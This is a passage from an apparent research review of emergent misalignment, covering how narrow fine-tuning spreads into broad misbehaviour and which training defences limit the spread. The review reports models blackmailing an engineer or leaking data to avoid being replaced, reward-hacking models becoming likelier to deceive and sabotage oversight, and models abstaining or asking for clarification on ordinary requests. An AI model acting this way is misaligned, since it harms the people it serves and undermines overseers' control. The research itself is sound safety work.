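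The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining. In Apertus, a second open model, most of the early "evil" directions had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also did not fine-tune a model on narrow bad data, so they show that a pretrained model contains directions that emergent misalignment could use, but not that it uses them.

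Vetter and colleagues tried to trace their persona features to particular kinds of text. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly, using the documents as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. The strongest matches included many stories of villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did, so the subject of the text is evidently not enough to cause it. An answer written in the assistant's voice may be better evidence about what kind of assistant the model should be, which would fit the persona account, but the difference could also come from the phrasing of model-written text.

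None of these studies compared models with deliberately different pretraining after fine-tuning them on the same narrow data, a comparison Warstadt and colleagues made for grammar. It is plausible that the broad changes originate in pretraining, but without that comparison the evidence is indirect.

### Spread through neighbouring features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. According to Vetter and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning data are more likely to cause emergent misalignment if the features they activate lie geometrically close to toxic features.

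Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 5,120 dimensions has at most 5,120 directions at right angles to each other, so with more features than that, some must overlap. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by 1 along the direction of a feature for careless code, and a toxic feature has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction. The activation along the toxic feature's direction then rises by 0.3, although nothing in the training data required it. Activation along a feature at right angles to the careless-code feature would not change. The spillover bound uses a similar idea, but with overlap between the effects of parameter changes instead of between features.

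On the persona account, the toxic feature grows because it helps to predict the training answers, whereas on the geometric account it can grow as a side effect even if it doesn't help. Nadaf's first-step measurements fit a mixture of the two, with a large general drift that also occurs with harmless chat and a small additional movement that depends on intent. The educational control favours the persona account. Minegishi and colleagues could reply that a request for insecure code changes which features the examples activate, but they would then need to show that those features lie further from the toxic ones.

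It is also uncertain whether superposition describes real language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists this as an open question because none of the studies it covers has directly counted the recoverable features in a layer of a trained network to see whether they outnumber its dimensions. But the geometric account only requires the relevant features to overlap, which can happen without superposition.

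Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, provide evidence for a different geometric explanation, based on the distance between prompts. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. Prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses the best layer for each combination and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted alignment scores from activations before the narrow fine-tuning, in both the pretrained and the instruction-trained model.

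Li and colleagues argue that their results refute the persona account. When they instructed models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the harmfulness of the answers mostly did not fall with distance. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions of the same models. But the correlations varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was about as strong for the instructed model as for the fine-tuned one (−0.66 and −0.65). A persona learned from medical examples might also be more active on prompts that resemble medical questions. The distance results count against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to a new character, but not against a persona whose strength depends on the prompt.

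Their objection to a single misalignment direction is harder to rebut. In Olmo, the directions from models trained on bad medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but the medical direction was unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from that model raised them to 15.3%.

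Nadaf found that three separately trained models had moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. But all three had learned from advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and Li and colleagues also find these datasets to be alike. In Nadaf's model, code did share the persona subspace before fine-tuning, so datasets might use different parts of a common structure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also reports partial sharing, with three of the five attention heads most associated with misalignment in the same places in every fine-tuned model.

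The persona and geometric explanations may be compatible, since pretraining also shapes the geometry. According to the survey of superposition, correlations between features affect the best way for a network to arrange them. If careless advice and cruelty often come from the same characters in the pretraining text, that correlation could place their features close together. Under both explanations, the cause would then be representations that the model had before the narrow fine-tuning.

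### Whether narrowly tuned models are typical

Developers normally train chatbots on varied data, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of examples of one kind may behave unusually. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, six of them emergently misaligned. They ran each model and its original version on the first few words of random web text and averaged the difference in activations. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning data, the difference revealed the subject of that data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments".

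An AI agent that saw these readings and could send five prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example has the same theme, a model can reduce its error by representing that theme on every input. Deleting this constant signal made the models they tested worse on their fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better on ordinary text. This suggests that emergent misalignment may have a less interesting explanation: fine-tuning simply makes the model more reckless on every input because no training example discourages recklessness.

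The objection applies more to some of the evidence than to the rest. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning could easily pick up a constant signal about the subject. Vetter and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing good and bad advice on the same subject, and Nadaf extracted the persona subspace before the bad fine-tuning. A constant push also doesn't by itself explain why insecure code pushes a model towards cruelty and not just towards more code. For that to happen, the model must already connect insecure code with cruelty in some way.

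These models may still be atypical, because more varied training data might prevent the broad change. In tests on models that had learned false facts, adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents clearly reduced the traces, and adding two per document removed most of them. With the added texts, some models learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues did not repeat these tests with misaligned models, so the results don't show how much misalignment would survive.

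Wang and colleagues tested somewhat more realistic conditions. When they mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice, mild misalignment appeared with 25% of the answers incorrect, but for code it took 75%. Every example still came from one domain, so the mixtures lacked the kind of variety that matters to Minder and colleagues. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only alongside some incoherence. Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, which can happen by accident in reinforcement learning. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the 44 questions, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

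## Predicting and limiting how far narrow training spreads

If the starting model influences how fine-tuning generalizes, measurements made before fine-tuning should predict how far the effects of narrow training will spread. Developers should also be able to limit the spread by changing how training uses the model's existing representations. Researchers have tried both, usually with models trained to give bad advice or write insecure code.

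### Forecasts from the starting model

The most accurate forecasts so far concern harmless facts. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that a language model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on statements linking Paris to the crab, Tokyo to the zebra and so on, without mentioning continents, and then asked about places they had left out. A model that answers "crab" for Munich must be drawing on what it already knew.

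Before fine-tuning, they had trained a linear probe to read the original answers from the model's activations. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy strongly predicted how well the new labels generalized, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. How reliably the model could state the original facts was a weaker predictor (0.63 to 0.74), so a model can evidently know a fact without being able to use it to generalize new labels. The correlation with probe accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how reliably the model stated the facts, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects occurred in pretraining text.

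This is close to what the extractability account predicts, and it holds in recent models with up to 27 billion parameters. Part of the correlation may arise because the probe and the fine-tuned model have almost the same task, which is to learn a pattern from the same small set of subjects and extend it to others. Mehri and Schütze didn't change any model's pretraining, so they show that the representation predicts generalization, not that it causes it.

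Emergent misalignment is harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on test prompts before narrow fine-tuning, and measured each prompt's activation along 150 random directions. They fitted a regression on these measurements to predict how harmless a judge would rate the answers after fine-tuning. On prompts left out of the regression, R² was between 0.22 and 0.52, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Guessing the average was typically off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, and the regression reduced that error by 3 to 7.5 points. Activations from the pretrained model worked about as well as those from the instruction-trained one. Much of the useful information was therefore present before any training as an assistant.

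These figures describe which questions will receive harmful answers, not how much harm there will be overall. The regression also needs scores from a model that has already been narrowly fine-tuned, so a developer couldn't use it to decide whether to start the fine-tuning. The same starting model showed different patterns after training on different datasets, so the starting model alone doesn't determine the outcome.

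Attempts to predict how far narrow training will spread have only partly succeeded. In one test, the method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) correctly predicted that an unintended behaviour would increase, but it forecast a rate of 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tried to predict only which datasets would cause the most spread. They measured whether pushing a model's activations towards a misaligned persona lowered its loss on the training examples. If it does, adopting the persona helps the model fit those examples, so training favours it. This measure ranked four datasets correctly, but a random ranking of four would be correct one time in 24.

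### One line for many training runs

A developer who can measure a behaviour in the training domain may be able to estimate it in other domains. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that image classifiers' accuracy on familiar test images strongly predicted their accuracy on unfamiliar ones, across many architectures and training settings. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in an unsafe persona, which gives dangerous advice, and a sycophantic one, which agrees with whatever the user believes.

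They fine-tuned five instruction-trained models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families. For the unsafe persona, the training data were bad advice on either medicine or extreme sports, and for the sycophantic one they were flattering answers about law or medicine. A judge model then measured how often each fine-tuned model showed the persona in its training domain and in others, such as cooking or home repairs. For each pair of domains, the two rates approximately satisfied

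Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_in).

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The intercept α sets the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%, and the slope β sets how fast the out-of-domain rate rises with the in-domain rate.

Suppose α is −0.8 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time has an in-domain position of 1, so its predicted position for home repairs is −0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, which corresponds to a rate of 42%. The table also shows the prediction when β falls to 0.4 and α stays the same.

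| In-domain rate | Position | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.6 | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 8% | 12% |
| 50% | 0 | 21% | 21% |
| 84% | 1 | 42% | 34% |
| 98% | 2 | 66% | 50% |

For most pairs of domains, a single line fitted the runs from all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. The fit is this close partly because Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate a millionfold, so their runs ranged from models that had learned nothing to models that showed the persona almost every time. Two behaviours that both increase with training will be correlated over such a range.

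As a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted worse than the held-out model's own average would have. OLMo was the clearest exception. Its slope was 0.16 when the training data was about extreme sports and the test questions were about medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

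The higher score for sycophancy is less impressive than it looks, because sycophancy appeared at nearly the same rate in every domain. Predicting the same rate for every domain would have worked well.

These lines also describe a milder kind of spread than the answers about enslaving humans. All the safety questions asked for practical advice, and the judge was strict. It classified 25.4% of a large sample of answers as unsafe, whereas the criteria that Betley and colleagues used for misalignment flagged only 4.3%. The relation was approximately linear under both standards.

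### Moving along the line and changing its slope

Most of the usual training settings affect narrow learning and its spread together. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the same line relating the two. For Qwen2.5-14B, switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning or changing the weight decay shifted a line's slope by at most 0.13. A lower setting reduced unsafe advice about home repairs mainly because the model had learned less of the unsafe medical advice.

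The linear models of spillover suggest that a smaller or more constrained update to the same layers may shrink both the intended change and the side effects. LoRA constrains the update but still changes layers throughout the network.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with 29 learning schedules, which vary the size of training steps over time. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice and looked for runs that had learned the data at least as well as another run but had better broad alignment. On only 24 test questions, some runs seemed up to 17 points better. On the larger question sets, the biggest advantage shrank to between 1.5 and about 4 points out of 100, so most of the earlier difference was probably noise. They tested only one model and one domain, and a different training method might still produce a narrower solution.

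Stopping training early can limit the spread if the narrow behaviour develops before the broad one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), misalignment after training on insecure code usually appeared about 93% of the way through, and stopping earlier avoided it in 71% of cases. After training on reckless medical advice, it appeared 39% of the way through, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the trained behaviour.

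Training only some of the layers changes the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For unsafe advice, the slope generally fell as the trained layers moved later in the network. From medicine to home repairs, for example, it was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers also gave a lower slope than training the whole model for all ten pairs of domains, with a median difference of 0.28.

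As the table with the two slopes shows, a shallower line helps only when the model has learned the narrow behaviour well. The actual runs followed this pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs that trained the first layers with runs that trained the last layers and reached nearly the same in-domain rate. Across all pairs, training the last layers reduced unsafe advice in other domains by a median of only 2 points, but the reduction was 28 points where both runs gave unsafe advice in their own domain at least half the time.

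Sycophancy spread almost equally whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. They suggest that it generalizes so easily that new domains behave like the training domain. Models may also agree with the user because of how a question is phrased, and the phrasing can be the same for law and for sport.

Training later layers limits useful transfer as well as harmful transfer, which is a drawback when the developer wants the model to generalize. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Training later layers again gave shallower slopes, this time for correct answers.

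Nobody has yet explained the effect of depth. Mukherjee and colleagues found that adding an unsafe direction to the activations worked best in the middle layers, not in the early layers, where one might expect to find the features for an unsafe persona. The slope showed no clear trend with depth.

Insecure code seems to be an exception to the shared line. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code using LoRA and full fine-tuning. After LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, although the fully fine-tuned model had also learned to write insecure code. With bad medical advice, both methods produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the specific coding habit and uses the existing persona instead,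 while full fine-tuning can learn the habit directly. They suggest that bad medical advice is already so close to the broad persona that extra capacity doesn't help. However, the two methods used different learning rates, and the result comes from a single model family.

The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues greatly reduced misalignment by rewriting advice as coding tasks, or coding tasks as advice, without changing the content. A line fitted to one kind of training data may therefore fail for another.

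### Whether a shared line counts against pretraining

The five models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied fall roughly on the same line, even though their pretraining differs and one of them, Falcon Mamba, isn't a transformer. This suggests that how far bad advice spreads depends mainly on the training data and the two domains. If pretraining determined the spread, one might expect a different line for each model family.

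But the models' pretraining probably has much in common. All of them learned from huge amounts of text, in which someone who is careless about medicine is likely to be careless about electrical wiring too. Models that learn this association should spread bad advice across topics in similar ways. The shared line shows that differences in their pretraining mattered little for this behaviour. It can't show what would happen in a model whose pretraining lacked the association, because the comparison included no such model.

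Some evidence suggests that larger changes to pretraining do matter. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that pretraining could change the line in the earlier study of image classifiers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), small models learned artificial tasks that had an aligned and a misaligned version. The researchers varied how much of the misaligned version the models saw in pretraining, trained them all to give aligned answers, and then fine-tuned them to give misaligned answers on one task. With more misaligned pretraining data, the spread to other tasks, relative to the change in the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 for the hardest task. The studies of personas in larger models lack this kind of comparison, though training on artificial tasks may not spread in the same way as training on advice.

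The shared line is evidence against the idea that each model's particular pretraining run determines how training on unsafe advice generalizes. It is consistent with the more plausible claim that pretraining on ordinary human text gives most models a similar association to generalize from.

### Changes that affect every prompt

Narrow training may also spread because prompts on different subjects have similar representations. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay along the main directions of the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely fine-tuning's effects on test prompts resembled its effects on training prompts, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. These figures use the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.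 Averaging over all the tokens reduced the 84% to about 25%.

A chatbot also receives every request inside the same template, so some tokens are identical whatever the user asks. If training attaches a new behaviour to those tokens, the behaviour could appear on any subject. The results at the last token fit this explanation, but they could also arise because the prompts ask for similar things.

*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) found a general shift of this kind in vision-language models, which process images and text. Training on a specialist field moved the activations in the same direction for every input. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty on the average activation at one layer:

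penalty = λ × ‖average activation of fine-tuned model − average activation of original model‖².

Activations for individual inputs can still change, as long as the changes cancel out on average. The penalty removed the shift and slightly improved the specialist skill. Training the model to keep its original answers for blank images worked less well. A model can meet that requirement by learning to recognize blank images and leaving the shift in place for all others. Whether the penalty would prevent misalignment in a language model is a separate question.

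Desirable behaviour can spread too far in a similar way. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in models' activations, found using only factual questions, that makes the models decline to answer when they lack the information. Adding this direction also made them abstain in 64% to 90% of friendly exchanges, up from 8% to 14%. One model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by explaining that there was no previous conversation. The experiment changed the activations without training the models, but the result suggests that training a model to abstain on hard questions could have the same side effect.

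### Blocking the broad solution during training

If fine-tuning reduces its loss by strengthening a broad persona, a developer can try to make that solution unavailable. Nadaf did so by removing the persona subspace, which prevented broad misalignment but also the narrow behaviour. Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), uses a similar operation:

1. Find directions in the activations that correspond to unwanted concepts, using either their main patterns of variation or a sparse autoencoder.
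2. Remove the parts of the activations that lie along those directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them.
3. Stop removing them when the model is in use.

Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The third step matters because it tests what the model has learned, not just whether the projection suppresses it.

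How much removing a persona interferes with the trained behaviour likely depends on the task. A model can write insecure code without representing a malicious character, so it can still learn the task when that persona is unavailable. But giving reckless medical advice is part of being a reckless adviser, so removing that character may also remove the trained behaviour, as seems to have happened in Nadaf's experiment.

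Pushing activations away from the persona during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion one, while subtracting random directions did not increase them. If the training answers require a persona activation of 1 and the developer subtracts 2, the weights must learn to supply 3, and all 3 remain once the subtraction stops. A projection avoids this because it returns the activation to zero however much the weights supply.

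The same arithmetic explains why adding the unwanted persona during training, a method called preventive steering, can help. If the developer supplies the activation of 1, the weights don't need to supply any, and the persona disappears when the developer stops adding it. Inoculation prompting does something similar by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant and leaving out the instruction afterwards. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, inoculation prompting reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. However, the behaviour might return if a user gives a similar instruction, and a test with ordinary prompts would miss this.

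### What the defences cost

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences under the same conditions. They wanted the model to learn a narrow, harmful behaviour without misbehaving elsewhere. A developer might legitimately want this, for example to produce realistic bad advice for testing medical students. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

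| Defence | Medical training: other subjects | Medical training: medical questions | Code training: other subjects | Code training: coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 | 4.0 | 51.6 |
| Keep output probabilities close to the original model's | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.4 | 25.7 |
| Keep activations close to the original model's | 20.2 | 51.3 | 3.6 | 53.0 |
| Preventive steering | 0.2 | 29.7 | 0.1 | 51.3 |
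| Inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 52.5 | 1.9 | 53.2 |
| Mix in random harmless examples | 4.4 | 52.0 | 0.6 | 51.7 |
| Mix in selected harmless examples | 1.5 | 52.4 | 0.3 | 52.8 |

Keeping the output probabilities close to the original model's reduces narrow learning the most, but it also lowers misalignment elsewhere by more than the typical line relating the two would predict. The medical behaviour fell from 51.7% to 35.8%. With a slope of 0.6, that drop would have lowered misalignment elsewhere only from 19.8% to about 14%, but it fell to 1.6%. The comparison is rough because the test questions differ from those of Mukherjee and colleagues.

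The same penalty can also prevent harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. The model solved 30% to 38% of the problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but 1% or less with the penalty. The penalty did not hurt its performance on questions in Faroese, a language that probably hardly appeared in its earlier training.

Preventive steering gave the lowest misalignment after medical training but lost over 40% of the narrow behaviour. It caused no such loss for code, as one would expect if insecure code doesn't depend on the persona. In reinforcement learning, however, it prevented the model from improving. A smaller model normally improved from 66% to 91% on mathematics problems, but with the evil direction added during training, it stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the strength. In reinforcement learning, the model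 learns from its own answers, and the added direction may have made those answers worse. Inoculation prompting preserved the narrow behaviour in both columns of the table and did not impede the mathematics training, but it only halved the misalignment.

Mixing in harmless examples kept the narrow behaviour intact, but when Kaczér and colleagues chose the examples at random, larger amounts made more of the model's answers incoherent. They therefore compared each candidate's loss under the aligned model with its average loss under several models that were already misaligned. They kept the examples on which the misaligned models had much higher loss and dropped refusals, which had contributed to the incoherence. Adding 5% of these examples reduced misalignment by an average of 94% over four training domains. After medical training, about 11% of answers were still incoherent, roughly the same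 as with no defence. Each figure comes from a single run.

The selected examples work much like the counterexamples in the grammar tasks. A helpful answer to an unrelated question is compatible with a rule such as "give bad medical advice" but not with "give bad advice", so it makes the labels favour the narrow rule. But here the developer doesn't have to know the shortcut in advance, because the misaligned models can identify useful examples automatically, even if they were misaligned in other domains. The examples that worked for insecure code came from comparisons with models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice.

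## Changing what a model has learned before safety training

Safety training is fine-tuning on examples of how a model should behave, and these examples fit many rules. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot only on conversations in which users ask how to poison someone and the chatbot refuses. At least three rules explain the refusals, but they differ on other inputs:

| Rule | A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | The model, working as an agent, could reach its goal by leaking private files |
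|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests about dangerous chemicals | Refuses | Rule doesn't apply |
| Refuse to help users who want to harm someone | Answers | Rule doesn't apply |
| Avoid harming people | Answers | Doesn't leak them |

The developer can eliminate the first rule by adding harmless questions about chemicals with helpful answers, which work like the counterexamples in the grammar tasks. To eliminate the second, the developer needs examples in which nobody asks for anything harmful and the model has to detect the harm itself. Developers can write some of these, but not for every situation a model will encounter.

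Training examples that are each reasonable on their own can still teach a model the wrong rule. In June 2026, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Anthropic found this problem in its Claude 4 models, whose safety data consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In tests where the model worked as an agent and was about to lose its position, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to the shortage of safety data involving tool use. They suggest that when the safety examples don't cover a situation, the model acts the way pretraining taught it to expect an AI to act in a dramatic story. In one of the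 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

If they are right, developers could try to change those expectations before safety training begins. Then, as with the old names for birds, when several rules fit the examples equally well, the model's earlier preference would determine which one it learns.

### A persona for telling the truth

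A model may connect true statements on different subjects before anyone trains it to be truthful. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it learns the connection from the people who wrote its pretraining text. Writers who are right about vaccines are often right about other subjects too, and they may share a style, such as formal prose. A model could represent these writers with a single truthful persona, and fine-tuning on a few true answers could then strengthen the whole persona.

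They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA, on true answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The remaining questions were about unrelated facts. Knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help with a question about weather and climate. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
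|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| True answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| False answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| General trivia | 24 | 15 | 45 |

The model became more truthful on new questions, and the trivia control suggests that practice at answering questions was not the reason. But the gain on the second set of misconceptions is well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have learned partly to contradict the question. After training on false answers, truthfulness fell clearly on both sets.

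To test whether the pretraining data produce the persona, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, an author applying the operator to 3 and 2 would write either 5 or 1. Three authors used all four operators. Four others used only three, and the researchers tested which meaning the model expected them to give the fourth.

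In one version of the data, two of the first three authors were almost always truthful and the third almost never was. The model predicted that a test author who had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth, and that an untruthful one would stay untruthful. In the other version, each of the first three authors was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model predicted that the most truthful of the four test authors would get the fourth operator wrong, because the most similar author in the data had done so. The test authors' equations followed the same pattern in both versions, so the difference came from the other authors.

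This is good evidence that the structure of the training text can determine how a pattern extends to new cases. But the experiment had no fine-tuning stage, and a label identified the author of every equation. Joshi and colleagues also assumed that true and false answers were equally hard to compute. They leave open whether a model would favour the simpler kind, as the extractability account would predict.

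### The same cheeses and two different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's fellows programme supported, directly tested whether training a model on text before safety training can determine which values it adopts. The study used midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, to train models on documents that discuss a Model Spec, a description of how the model should behave and why.

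The fine-tuning data were chat transcripts in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Li and colleagues wrote two Model Specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They midtrained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both copies on the same transcripts.

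The first model preferred affordable items in areas the transcripts never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because both models had the same fine-tuning, the difference must come from the documents.

Training on many pro-American documents might make a model more pro-American without changing what it learns from the cheese data. To check whether this explained the effect, Li and colleagues gave some models the documents and ordinary instruction training but no cheese transcripts. These models showed the values less strongly than the ones that received both the documents and the transcripts.

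Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment with six models and a stricter comparison. Let *T*(*d*, *c*) be how strongly a model shows a value, where *d* is 1 if it read the documents and *c* is 1 if it trained on the cheese transcripts. The combined effect beyond the two separate ones is

*T*(1, 1) − *T*(0, 1) − *T*(1, 0) + *T*(0, 0).

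If the documents alone raise the score by 0.10 and the transcripts alone raise it by 0.05, a rise of 0.15 from using both means the interaction is zero. Only a larger rise shows that the documents changed how the model generalized from the transcripts.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160* |
| Gemma | 0.115* | 0.043 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092* |
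| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199* | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084* | 0.062* |

Six of the twelve results are clearly positive (marked with an asterisk), and only Granite has a clearly positive result for both values. In three of the models, pro-American sentiment was stronger without the cheese transcripts than with them. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained each model once, whereas Li and colleagues used four seeds. The effect on generalization seems real but unreliable, and the direct effect of the documents explains part of the original result.

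### From conversations to actions

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In it, the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples contained only single exchanges with a user. The documents explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

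The table gives the percentage of tests in which the model took a harmful action. Baines and colleagues later retested the released models, and their figures follow the original ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: original, retest | Qwen3-32B: original, retest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68, 67 | 54, 51 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48, 48 | 14, 14 |
| Midtraining, then the same fine-tuning | 5, 3 | 7, 11 |

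The result for Qwen2.5 is large and reproducible. For Qwen3, fine-tuning alone produced most of the effect, and midtraining's advantage fell from 7 points to 3 in the retest. Both models had been through instruction training before they were trained on the documents, so this experiment, unlike the cheese experiment, changes a finished assistant.

More fine-tuning data can replace some of the midtraining. Li and colleagues kept the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples for the same result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many if the examples had no written reasoning and a tenth as many if they did. With plenty of reasoning examples, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful actions with or without midtraining, so this test can't distinguish the methods there, though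 a harder one might. The pattern resembles the grammar experiments, in which models with more pretraining needed fewer labels to learn the same rule.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

Developers disagree about whether to give a model explicit rules or to explain the values behind them. Li and colleagues compared three Model Specs with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another added explanations, and a third added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. They used the same amounts of midtraining and fine-tuning data for each spec.

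Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions. Explanations did more to prevent one fault, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this fault fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% with bare rules to 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations. The experiment supports explaining rules, but it doesn't show that a model needs explanations instead of more detailed rules.

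Kutasov and colleagues found that fine-tuning examples also work better when they include reasons. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the test. This reduced harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice. The assistant acted acceptably in both sets, but a refusal with an explanation gives the model more evidence of the intended rule, because an assistant that merely ignores an opportunity for sabotage may be concentrating on its task.

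They achieved a similar improvement with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This dataset looked much less like the test, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. A developer can therefore make safety data less ambiguous without listing every dangerous situation, but the reasons need to be written carefully. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's guidelines, harmful behaviour rose to 19%.

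### Pretraining on stories about AI

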